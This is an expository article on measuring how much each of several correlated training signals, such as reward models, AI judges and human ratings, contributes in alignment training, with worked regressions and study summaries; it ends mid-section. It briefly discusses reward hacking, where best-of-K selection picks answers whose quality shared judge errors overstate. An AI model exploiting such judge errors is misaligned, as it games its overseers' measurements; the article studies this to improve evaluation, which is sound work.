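# Judging which of several correlated training signals matter in AI alignment

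## Why training signals overlap and what "matters" can mean

In the training of large language models, a training signal is any score or label that developers use to steer the model, such as a person's choice between two answers, an AI judge's rating or the result of a unit test. Developers usually train on several signals at once because they want answers that are honest, harmless and correct, and no single score captures all of that. Each score stands in for a quality, called its oversight objective, that is hard to measure directly. The scores tend to rise and fall together. A response that scores high on helpfulness usually scores high on correctness too, so a developer who collects both scores has reason to ask whether the second adds anything, and the answer depends heavily on what "adds" means.

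### How a policy learns from several signals

The policy is the model being trained. In a common recipe, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and each signal gives every response a score. The training code puts the scores on a common scale, adds them with fixed weights, and compares each response's total with the average for that prompt. It then adjusts the policy to make responses with above-average totals more likely and the others less likely.

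Some signals are short programs, such as a check that code runs. Others are reward models, which predict how good people would judge a response to be. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. People compare two responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model gives each response a number, and a logistic function turns the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first. Training adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit the recorded choices.

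A large training run can mix many kinds of signal. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, on four kinds of task in one run. They rewarded responses to mathematics and coding prompts for correctness and brevity. Instruction-following responses received a rule-based check and a rubric score, which is the weighted share of listed criteria that the response meets. Writing responses received the rubric score, the brevity reward and a general preference score from a reward model. Rewards within these groups were correlated, and Bai and colleagues warn that summing them can count the same variation twice.

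The size of that effect follows from algebra. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, start from scores that all have the same spread. The covariance between the weighted total and any one score is that score's own weight plus, for every other score, the other's weight times the correlation between the two. Positively correlated scores therefore increase each other's covariance with the total. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to call software tools. At the correlations they estimated during training, the cross-terms between rewards account for 34% of the variance of a plain sum of two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. They add that this is a fault only under some interpretations of the weights, and that a developer who intends the weights to apply to the raw rewards, overlap included,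 has nothing to correct.

### Where the overlap comes from

One person or model often supplies several of the scores. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. For each group, it measured how closely ratings on different criteria matched, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Among crowd workers, the six pairs of criteria averaged 0.45, and no pair fell below 0.36. Among experts, the average was 0.05. That average understates the agreement in two pairs (coherence with relevance at 0.52, consistency with fluency at 0.43) because the other four were slightly negative. Still, the experts separated how a summary is organised from whether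 it is faithful and well formed, while the crowd workers' four ratings were close to a single general impression.

Examiners call this spread of a general impression into separate ratings the halo effect. Instructions to raters can add to the overlap. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall quality scores tracked specific errors more closely when annotators also had to check for those errors. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found extreme overlap in the ratings of an AI judge, GPT-4, which is now long superseded. When GPT-4 scored several attributes in one output, the scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores.

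More recent measurements show a weaker halo effect and how hard it is to distinguish from real quality. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. Each judge's raw sub-scores correlated at between 0.48 and 0.79, mostly because students who write well in one respect tend to write well in others. After a statistical model accounted for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, the average remaining correlation was about 0.26. In a test on six cheaper judges, scoring each competency in a separate call cut the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

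Reward models can overlap even when different teams build them. A developer makes a reward model by training an existing language model, the base model, further on preference data, so two reward models with the same base inherit the same leanings. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to a question about "the greatest thing ever". The choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much the models' rankings differed. When one developer used the same preference data on two bases, the reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models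 Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the base models' word probabilities and reproduced it in new reward models trained on identical data. This inheritance also limits what a developer gains by combining reward models that share a base. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), groups of reward models with separately pretrained bases consistently outperformed groups with a shared base.

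Preference data circulate too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looked at the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and found that 16 of them used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on highly similar data. A developer can also create every kind of sharing at once. In *ENCORE*, a single AI judge rated about 70,000 pairs of responses against ten safety rules, and one network with ten outputs learned to reproduce the ratings. Those ten signals have one rater, one base model and one dataset behind them, and any mistakes of the judge can pass into all ten. (Separate judges are no sure protection, since a judge tends to mark a wrong answer correct when it shares the error, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found.)

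Some overlap would remain even with perfect raters, because good qualities go together and some depend on others. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses seven rewards for code, several of which form a chain. The compilation reward requires valid syntax, the runtime reward requires successful compilation, and the reward for passing every test requires a run without errors. Developers also deliberately make some signals depend on others, which is sensible but adds correlation. Bai and colleagues cap the preference score at the rubric score whenever the rubric score falls below 0.5, so that fluent prose cannot make up for missed requirements. Olaleye and colleagues set their format, length and structure rewards to zero whenever the answer earns no accuracy reward.

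Any of these causes can produce the same correlation coefficient. Two judges' scores may correlate at 0.9 because both judges detect good answers or because both prefer long ones, and only a comparison with a trusted result, called the outcome measure, can distinguish the two cases.

### The problem in published data

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. It is old for this field, but it is a convenient illustration because the paper reports both the separate correlations and a joint analysis. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Here, helpfulness is the outcome measure and the other four ratings are the signals. Squaring a signal's correlation with the outcome gives the share of the outcome's variance that the signal explains by itself in a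 linear regression.

The table does this for HelpSteer and for its successor, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2*.

| Signal | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Variance explained alone | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 72.7% | 0.9430 | 88.9% |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 40.3% | 0.4979 | 24.8% |
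| Complexity | 0.2361 | 5.6% | 0.1805 | 3.3% |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 6.5% | 0.0600 | 0.4% |

In the 2023 HelpSteer paper, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness. A regression on all four signals, from the same analysis of the same ratings, explains 73.0%, so the other three signals together add about 0.3 percentage points. Adding a predictor to an ordinary regression never lowers the variance explained, so correctness and coherence together must explain between 72.7% and 73.0%. Coherence therefore adds at most about 0.3 points to correctness, even though it explains about 40% of the variance on its own.

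Yet the paper reports a statistically significant contribution from every attribute. This is not a contradiction, because a significance test only checks whether a contribution differs from zero, and with tens of thousands of ratings even a minute one will pass. If the regression used all 37,120 responses and treated them as independent, a signal would reach the usual 5% threshold by adding about 0.003 percentage points. At that sample size, significance is almost no guide to whether a signal is worth using.

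Some of the 0.8525 probably comes from how the responses were rated. According to the *HelpSteer2* paper, the first dataset had one annotator per response, so the same person rated both helpfulness and correctness. The definitions also overlap, because the guidelines for correctness ask whether the response covers everything the instruction required, which is a large part of being helpful. *HelpSteer2* used at least three annotators per response, but each still rated all five attributes.

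In the second dataset, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness was 0.50, down from 0.63 in the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger models that wrote the newer responses. Average coherence had risen to 3.64 out of 4, and a quality that nearly every response has does little to distinguish good responses from bad ones. How much a signal matters therefore depends partly on the responses it scores, and training changes those responses.

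### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks whether coherence "matters" in HelpSteer could be asking any of four things.

A signal can matter in the sense that it works alone. Coherence does so moderately well, at 40%. This sense is the relevant one for a developer who must choose a single signal.

A developer who already collects correctness ratings and wants to cut costs should ask whether the signal is needed given the others. It is hardly needed for predicting the helpfulness rating, but the answer can change with the outcome being predicted. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts on five rubric criteria and concluded that the five most likely reflect two or three underlying factors. Every criterion still carried distinct information about the final decision to accept or reject, three of them by blocking acceptance close to the threshold.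 A criterion that looks redundant on average can therefore still be the only one that catches a particular kind of failure.

How much a signal matters can mean what share of the joint result it should get. Separately, the four HelpSteer signals explain 72.7%, 40.3%, 5.6% and 6.5% of the variance, which adds up to 125%, but together they explain only 73.0%. If we credit each signal only with what it adds to the other three, coherence, complexity and verbosity get at most 0.3 points each, and most of the 73.0 points are left unassigned unless correctness accounts for them. Dividing the total requires a rule for the part that several signals could each have explained. The data don't provide this rule, so someone has to choose it, and reasonable choices differ.

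A signal can matter in the sense that removing it from training would change the resulting model. A regression on finished ratings can mislead here, because the policy responds to the signals it is trained on. The 2023 paper *HelpSteer* includes a test of this. It trained a model with SteerLM, a method that teaches a model to write responses matching stated attribute scores, and then repeated the training with one attribute left out at a time. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The model trained on all the attributes scored 7.54. The score fell to 6.92 without correctness and to 7.13 without coherence. Leaving out verbosity, a weak predictor of helpfulness, lowered the score to 7.07, a slightly larger drop than for coherence.

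Those drops do not match the regression, in which coherence and verbosity add almost nothing. However, two things changed at once. The signals now shaped a policy, and an AI grader's score replaced the human helpfulness rating as the outcome. The paper gives one score per variant with no error bars, so the ordering of 7.07 and 7.13 deserves little weight, but the wider gap is harder to dismiss. A signal can be almost useless for predicting existing ratings and still affect what a model learns to write.

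Leave-one-out ablation, Shapley attribution and dominance analysis are established ways of comparing correlated signals, but they do not all address the same one of these questions. They can therefore rank the same signals differently without any of the rankings being wrong.

### The terms, and an example with three signals

A comparison of signals starts with a value function, usually written v(S), which gives the outcome when only the signals in the set S are used. The outcome could be a benchmark score after a training run, or something that takes much less compute, such as R-squared. R-squared is the share of the outcome measure's variance that a set of signals explains in a regression with the best linear weights. It ranges from 0 (none of the variance) to 1 (all of it).

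A signal's marginal contribution is the change in v when we add that signal to a given set of others. A signal has one marginal contribution for each set we could add it to, and the four questions differ largely in which of these contributions they involve.

Suppose a developer has three signals and, for a sample of responses, a trusted outcome. A helpfulness judge, H, and a correctness judge, C, each correlate at 0.6 with the outcome and at 0.9 with each other. A safety checker, S, correlates at only 0.4 with the outcome and not at all with H or C. The numbers are invented, and they carry no sampling error. With three signals there are eight possible sets, counting the empty one. (Braces mark a set's members below, so that {S} is the safety checker by itself.)

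| Signals used | R-squared | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | nothing to predict with |
| {H} | 0.36 | 0.6² |
| {C} | 0.36 | 0.6² |
| {S} | 0.16 | 0.4² |
| {H, C} | 0.379 | formula below |
| {H, S} | 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 |
| {C, S} | 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 |
| {H, C, S} | 0.539 | 0.379 + 0.16 |

Because S is uncorrelated with the two judges, its 0.16 simply adds to whatever they achieve. H and C need more care. For two signals whose correlations with the outcome are a and b, and whose correlation with each other is r, the formula is

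R-squared = (a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²).

With a = b = 0.6 and r = 0.9, the numerator is 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.648 = 0.072. The denominator is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the fraction is 0.379.

So C's marginal contribution is 0.36 when it joins the empty set and 0.019 when it joins H. The best way to combine two equally good judges is to average them, which helps when they make different mistakes that partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.9, the judges make mostly the same mistakes, so adding the second one helps little.

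The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate how strongly two of HelpSteer's ratings correlate. Coherence explains 40.3% alone but adds no more than about 0.3 points to what correctness explains, so the two sets of ratings must correlate at between 0.69 and 0.79, well below 0.9. A weaker signal can therefore be unnecessary without being a near-copy of a stronger one, if its link to the outcome comes almost entirely from what the two share.

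Redundancy is information about the outcome that two or more signals share. For H and C, we can measure it by adding their separate R-squared values and subtracting the joint value: 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.379 = 0.341. Each judge therefore explains nearly all of the variance that the other explains.

That subtraction can also come out negative, which means the pair explains more than the sum of what each signal explains alone. The usual cause is a suppressor, a signal that predicts little alone but improves prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another. Suppose we replace C with a word count that is uncorrelated with the outcome but correlates at 0.5 with H, because the helpfulness judge scores long answers too high. The formula gives 0.36 / 0.75 = 0.48, up from 0.36 for H alone. The regression gives the word count a negative weight, which corrects for the judge's bias toward length. Screening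 signals by their separate correlations with the outcome would have eliminated the word count.

R-squared assumes the best weights have been fitted, but a training run that adds up its rewards with weights fixed in advance doesn't fit any. If H, C and S are put on a common scale and added with equal weights, the covariance rule from Olaleye and colleagues gives the total a covariance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 with H, the same with C, and 1 with S. Despite the equal weights, the total follows either judge almost twice as strongly as it follows the safety checker, the only signal that doesn't share its information with another.

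## Choosing the outcome and measuring the overlap

Every R-squared in the example with H, C and S depends on a trusted outcome, which the example assumed. A real developer has to choose one and then find out how much of the agreement between signals comes from shared mistakes. An error in either step affects every later number.

### What to measure the signals against

Held-out human labels, which are not used to train any of the signals, suit qualities that people have to judge, such as helpfulness. They are expensive, and people often disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) used datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of responses. On average, 63% of annotators sided with the majority in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries.

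Verifiable correctness avoids the disagreement. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests. Only some tasks allow this, and the check is useless if every response gets the same result. This happened in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* when Afrin and Shihab (2026) gave a standard set of coding problems to a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and none of its programs passed. The choice of outcome also limits which signals can matter. Even a very good safety checker will contribute little to accuracy on school mathematics.

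A behavioural safety test runs the trained policy on prompts designed to draw out harmful or dishonest behaviour, and counts the failures. This comes closest to what a developer wants to know, because it measures the policy rather than a table of scores. However, it needs a new training run for every set of signals, and failures are usually rare. Suppose a policy fails on 10 of 500 prompts (2%), and on 15 (3%) after we drop one signal. If the two sets of failures are independent, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, as large as the difference. We would need around 2,000 prompts for the difference to reach two standard errors.

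Scores from another reward model are the easiest outcome to obtain, since the model can score any number of responses overnight. But that model may share mistakes with the signals under test, and those mistakes would then count in a signal's favor. Suppose the developer in our example has no trusted labels and instead uses a reward model, M, with the same base model and training data as H and C. M has a correlation of 0.9 with both H and C and, like them, is uncorrelated with S.

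| Signals used | R-squared, trusted outcome | R-squared, M as the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| {H} | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| {S} | 0.16 | 0 |
| {H, C} | 0.379 | 0.853 |
| {H, C, S} | 0.539 | 0.853 |

H and C now look more than twice as good as they are, and the safety checker looks worthless. The developer would see no sign of these errors in the right-hand column. The choice is circular because the signals that most resemble M score highest, and M is only as trustworthy as those signals.

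*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided a version of this problem. It tested AI judges on RewardBench rather than on its successor, because language models from the same families as the judges had helped produce some of the successor's reference labels.

Taking the reference from a different family helps less than one might hope. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so a signal that looked useful against one could easily look harmful against the other. (There is one case where a reward model is a perfectly good outcome. If the aim is to replace an expensive judge with cheap ones, then reproducing its scores is the goal, mistakes included.)

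### Small changes to the outcome can reshuffle credit

After choosing a kind of outcome, the developer still has to turn it into a number, and there are more ways to do this than it may seem. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied this for individual data points rather than signals. Their value function, which they call a utility function, is the performance of a model trained on a subset of the data. They credited each point with its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the points could be added.

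Diehl and Wilson then varied three choices that analysts could reasonably make differently. The first was the size below which a subset counts as leaving the model untrained, since a handful of examples barely trains a model. They set this threshold at values up to 10% of the dataset. For regression tasks, they switched between mean squared error and its square root. For classification tasks, they varied the penalty on the false positive rate from 1 to 1.5 times the credit for the true positive rate. None of these choices changes the model trained on the full dataset.

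The tests covered three classification and two regression tasks, with the value assigned to each point scaled so that the average was 1. In a dataset about credit, the small-subset threshold alone could move the median point's value by about 5, and some points' values by up to 15. Across all the tasks, between 2% and 5% of points switched between being kept and being dropped under a rule that removes the lowest-ranked tenth. That is equivalent to 20% to 50% of the number of points the rule removes.

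The small-subset problem is milder for a developer with three or four signals than for one with hundreds of data points. It remains because the developer still has to define what training on a single signal means and decide whether that run gets the same number of steps and the same total reward scale as the others.

The problem of units applies here too. In our example, S adds 0.16 to R-squared whether it joins first or last. If we instead measure success by the typical size of the prediction error, in standard deviations of the outcome (the square root of 1 − R-squared), S cuts that error by 0.083 when it works alone and by 0.109 when it joins H and C. Any method that averages over several subsets will then give S a different share, even though the data and predictions are the same. Diehl and Wilson point out that leave-one-out values are safer here because they compare every reduced set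 with the same full set. A change of units that preserves order can therefore alter the sizes of these values but never their ranking.

Diehl and Wilson also show that an analyst who wants to favour particular data points can search these choices for the one that favours them most, with little extra computation. A team that wanted its own judge to look important could do the same. To guard against this, analysts can fix the outcome, its units and the treatment of small sets before computing any credit, then repeat the calculation under a few defensible alternatives and give little weight to a ranking that holds under only one of them.

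### When the people behind the labels disagree

Preference datasets usually reduce several people's votes to a single majority label. This can erase a signal's contribution completely.

Suppose everyone agrees on half of a set of response pairs, and people split 60 to 40 on the other half. One reward model always predicts the majority's choice. Another always predicts the minority group's choice, so it matches the majority on the first half and opposes it on the second. Measured against the majority label, the minority model is right 50% of the time, the same as chance, and it adds nothing to the majority model, which already gets every label right.

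Now suppose the target is the share of people who prefer each response. The majority model in effect predicts that everyone agrees, so on the split pairs it is off by 0.4, and its mean squared error over all the pairs is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. If the two models vote with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the vote shares match the population exactly and the error falls to zero. The minority model, which was worthless under the previous target, is now needed to predict the shares correctly.

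Halpern and colleagues call a weighted group of reward models pairwise calibrated when, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer each response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They built these groups one model at a time, training each new model on the gap between the observed votes and the group's current prediction. On four datasets, one of which used model scores in place of human votes, groups of two to four models had lower error on held-out prompts than any single reward model that only picks a winner could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models.

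This does not mean that each added model represents the views of a real group of people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of opinion fit the same vote shares if we don't know who cast which vote. A developer may also want a single answer to some questions, such as whether to help with a plainly dangerous request, however much opinion varies. But a low score against majority labels is weak evidence that a signal carries no information about what people want.

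### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Once the developer has measured an outcome, they can work out how much of the correlation between two signals' scores comes from real quality and how much from shared mistakes. A signal's error is the part of its score that the outcome does not explain. Correlation between the two signals' errors limits the value of adding the second signal.

If two signals correlate at a and b with the outcome and at r with each other, their errors correlate at

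(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The errors of H and C correlate at (0.9 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.84. If their errors were independent, their scores would correlate at only 0.36, so most of the 0.9 comes from shared mistakes. The safety checker's scores are uncorrelated with H's, but its errors correlate with H's at −0.33. Both signals follow the outcome, which by itself would make their scores correlate at 0.24. Since the actual correlation is zero, their errors must tend to go in opposite directions, so they partly cancel when we combine the two signals.

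### Across prompts or within one prompt

A correlation also depends on which responses are included. Scores vary both between prompts and between answers to the same prompt, and a correlation computed over all the scores mixes the two kinds of variation.

Common training recipes use only the differences between answers to the same prompt. When the training code compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt, anything that raises the scores of all answers to that prompt equally cancels out. The same happens in the usual way of training a reward model, where adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the training loss unchanged.

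The variation between prompts, which drops out, can be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used eighteen released reward models and AI judges to score responses from HelpSteer. Between 45% and 65% of the variation in their scores lay between prompts, compared with 26% for the human ratings. Suppose half the variance of each of two signals lies between prompts, and the signals agree perfectly about prompts but not at all about the answers to any one prompt. Their correlation across all the answers is 0.5. A developer might remove one as partly redundant, even though the two are unrelated within each prompt, which is the only variation the training update uses.

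For other purposes, the differences between prompts matter. A developer who keeps the best 30% of responses in a dataset, for example, has to compare answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that were identical except that some had an extra term in the loss, which ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. They tested the models on 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. But the version with the term selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of this gain disappeared when a third version learned from averages that belonged to the wrong prompts, so the gain came mainly from the information about prompts rather than from the extra term itself.

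They also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average for that prompt, estimated from separate reference answers. This doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked, but the average rating of the selected responses still fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. Responses selected using the original scores had averaged 3.20 to 3.33, and random selection would have averaged 2.83.

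The same signal can be useful for filtering data and useless for ranking answers, or the reverse. We should therefore process the scores in the analysis the same way the training code will. For example, if training subtracts prompt averages, we should subtract them before computing any correlation or R-squared.

### How noise in a signal hides its contribution

An AI judge may give a different score when it reads the same response again. A signal's reliability is the share of its variance that would repeat on a second reading. Random noise weakens all of a signal's correlations, multiplying each by the square root of the signal's reliability.

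Suppose C has a reliability of 0.7 and the figures given so far describe its noise-free scores. Noise lowers its observed correlation with the outcome from 0.6 to 0.50, and its correlation with H from 0.9 to 0.75. C now adds less to H, even though the two are less correlated. The formula for two signals gives a joint R-squared of 0.366, so C adds 0.006 to the R-squared for H alone, down from 0.019.

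The effect on H's added contribution is larger. C alone now explains only 0.252, so H adds 0.114 to C, six times as much as before, even though H itself has not changed. Noise alone can therefore make one judge look dispensable and the other essential, even when both capture the outcome equally well.

The remedy is to have the judge score each response several times and average the scores. If a single score has a reliability of 0.7, the average of four has a reliability of 0.90. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, averaging ten ratings per response. Averaging reduces only random error, so if a judge consistently favors long answers, that bias will remain in the average.

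Noise in the outcome does less harm to this kind of analysis. It multiplies every R-squared by the outcome's reliability, so all the contributions shrink in the same proportion and keep their order. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put that reliability at 0.73 for the three-rater averages in HelpSteer2's training data. The same noise does real damage when we measure correlated errors.

### The effective number of signals

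A single figure can summarise how much the errors overlap. Take J signals whose errors all have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J²:

(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

If the errors were independent, averaging n signals would give a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of signals:

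n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The effective number is J when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For H and C it is 2/1.84, or about 1.1. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, and adding more similar signals can't raise it above that limit.

Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority label of 100 human annotators, then correlated the models' errors across items. The mean correlation between models was 0.391, so the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges at the same mean correlation could raise that number only to about 2.6, and groups of five of the nine judges already averaged 1.96.

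The vote of all nine judges was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently, the panel was correct on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using judges from different companies made little difference, since judges from the same family correlated at about 0.44 and those from different families at 0.39. The models are no longer current (GPT-4o was one of them), but newer judges seem to have the same problem.

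In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by running five small open models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.206 and an effective number of 3.51. They also compared these judges with three much stronger ones, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on the same 400 pairs.

| Judges | Number | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
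|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three strong models | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Mixed panel | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel combines six strong judges with five small ones. The study counted ties as wrong, which lowers the accuracy of the small models' majority vote. The three strong judges have the lowest effective number but the most accurate majority vote. The effective number reflects how independent the judges' errors are and ignores how many errors they make, so it doesn't measure quality. Choosing the panel with the highest effective number would mean picking the mixed panel, which is less accurate than the three strong judges.

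An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of pairs, choosing pairs where judges strongly biased toward one answer position already favored the rejected response. The correlation among all the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though majority decisions became less reliable. The whole table of pairwise correlations is therefore worth checking before trusting its average.

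Correlated errors also distort significance tests. Ten judges who vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one category. They found a significant difference in 79% of draws when they pooled all the votes, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

### Errors that every judge shares

Measuring all these error correlations required an outside reference. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer without one cannot, in general, estimate the errors from the judges' disagreements.

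In their argument, each judge's score is the true quality of the response plus that judge's error. If every judge gives extra points to long answers, we could describe the scores as quality plus a shared bias toward length, or we could count length as part of quality and say the judges have no such bias. Both descriptions produce the same scores, so we can't use the scores to tell which is right. This means we can't detect a mistake that all the judges share, called a common-mode error, from their scores alone. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges, which averaging already reduces.

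An outside reference fixes this only if it is accurate. We measure a judge's error by subtracting the reference from the judge's score, so if the reference is too high on some response, every judge appears too low by the same amount. Noise in the reference therefore looks like an error that all the judges share. If the noise has variance τ², it adds τ² to the covariance between any two judges' measured errors. For example, if two judges have independent errors of variance 1 and the reference noise has variance 0.25, their measured errors will correlate at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

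Errors in right-or-wrong labels have a similar effect, which is largest for accurate judges. If judges err independently on 4% of pairs and 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the judges would score about 92% and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.46. This is because on each mislabelled pair, nearly all the judges would answer correctly and be marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found a fairly close correlation, 0.56, for three strong judges with 92% accuracy. I have no evidence that their labels contain that many mistakes, but an error rate of a few percent would be enough to account for much of the result.

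The effect is much smaller for weak judges. When Hossain and colleagues flipped between 1% and 10% of the labels, the ten small judges' correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

Two references can remove the contamination. We measure each judge's error against each reference, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors. Noise that appears in only one set contributes nothing to it, so the judges' own shared error remains. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation where the average of four judges had a true error variance of 0.625. With a single reference, the estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as they increased the noise in that reference, while with two references it stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

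The correction works only if the references make independent mistakes, which the simulation guaranteed. An exact answer check paired with human ratings might come close to meeting this condition. Two reward models probably will not, because any mistake they share stays in the estimate and again looks like the judges' error.

### What selection does with the remaining error

A small error shared by the judges matters more when a system searches for high scores than when we only average scores. Suppose a policy writes K answers to a prompt and we keep the one with the highest average score. That answer may be the best, or it may be the one whose quality the judges overestimate most. The more answers we try, the more likely we are to find one with a large error in its favour.

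Afrin and Shihab show that if the average error has variance v and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the score of the answer selected from K candidates overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice that limit. An error that is the same for every answer to the prompt also inflates the score, but it cannot affect which answer is selected.

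The effective number of judges affects the limit through v. If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and K is 32, nine independent judges give a limit of 0.88. If the nine judges' errors instead have Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the limit is 1.78, and even an infinite number of such judges would only lower it to 1.65. These limits are upper bounds. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12%.

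Their main test with real models used five open reward models, three of them from one family. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and an exact answer check determined their true quality. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible panels on 120 held-out problems. The average of all five reward models picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than single reward models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced the overstatement. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably picked more correct answers than the plain average. About 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so even the full panel usually failed to pick a correct answer when there was one. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

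In an earlier test, four reward models had an effective number of only about 1.5. With one of the two writers, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80, but reduced the loss in quality only from 1.80 to 1.62. The reference in that test was a held-out reward model, so the circularity described earlier applies to these figures.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-reference method into a guarantee for real data, with the exact answer check as one reference and a held-out reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so in all 855 configurations the guarantee was no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs.

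## Leave-one-out ablation: removing one signal at a time

Once a developer has chosen an outcome, the most direct way to check whether a signal is needed is to repeat the fit or training run without it and record how far the outcome falls. The fall is the signal's leave-one-out value, v(all signals) − v(all signals except this one). For n signals, this takes n + 1 fits, one with all the signals and one for each removal.

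Statisticians call the regression version LOCO, for "leave out covariates" (predictors). Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it as the increase in mean squared prediction error when we drop a predictor and refit the model on the rest. Dividing that increase by the variance of the outcome gives the fall in R-squared. They fit the models on one part of the data and compare the predictions on another, then rotate the parts.

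### What the loss consists of

When the best prediction of the outcome is a weighted sum of the signals, the loss has a simple form. Suppose we remove a signal X whose coefficient in the full regression is β. The full prediction contains the term βX. After refitting, the other signals take over whatever part of X they can predict. If X̂ is the best prediction of X from the others, then βX̂ replaces βX, and the new prediction differs from the old one by β(X − X̂). The errors of the full regression are uncorrelated with every signal, so the mean squared error rises by exactly the average square of that difference:

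leave-one-out value = β² × variance of (X − X̂).

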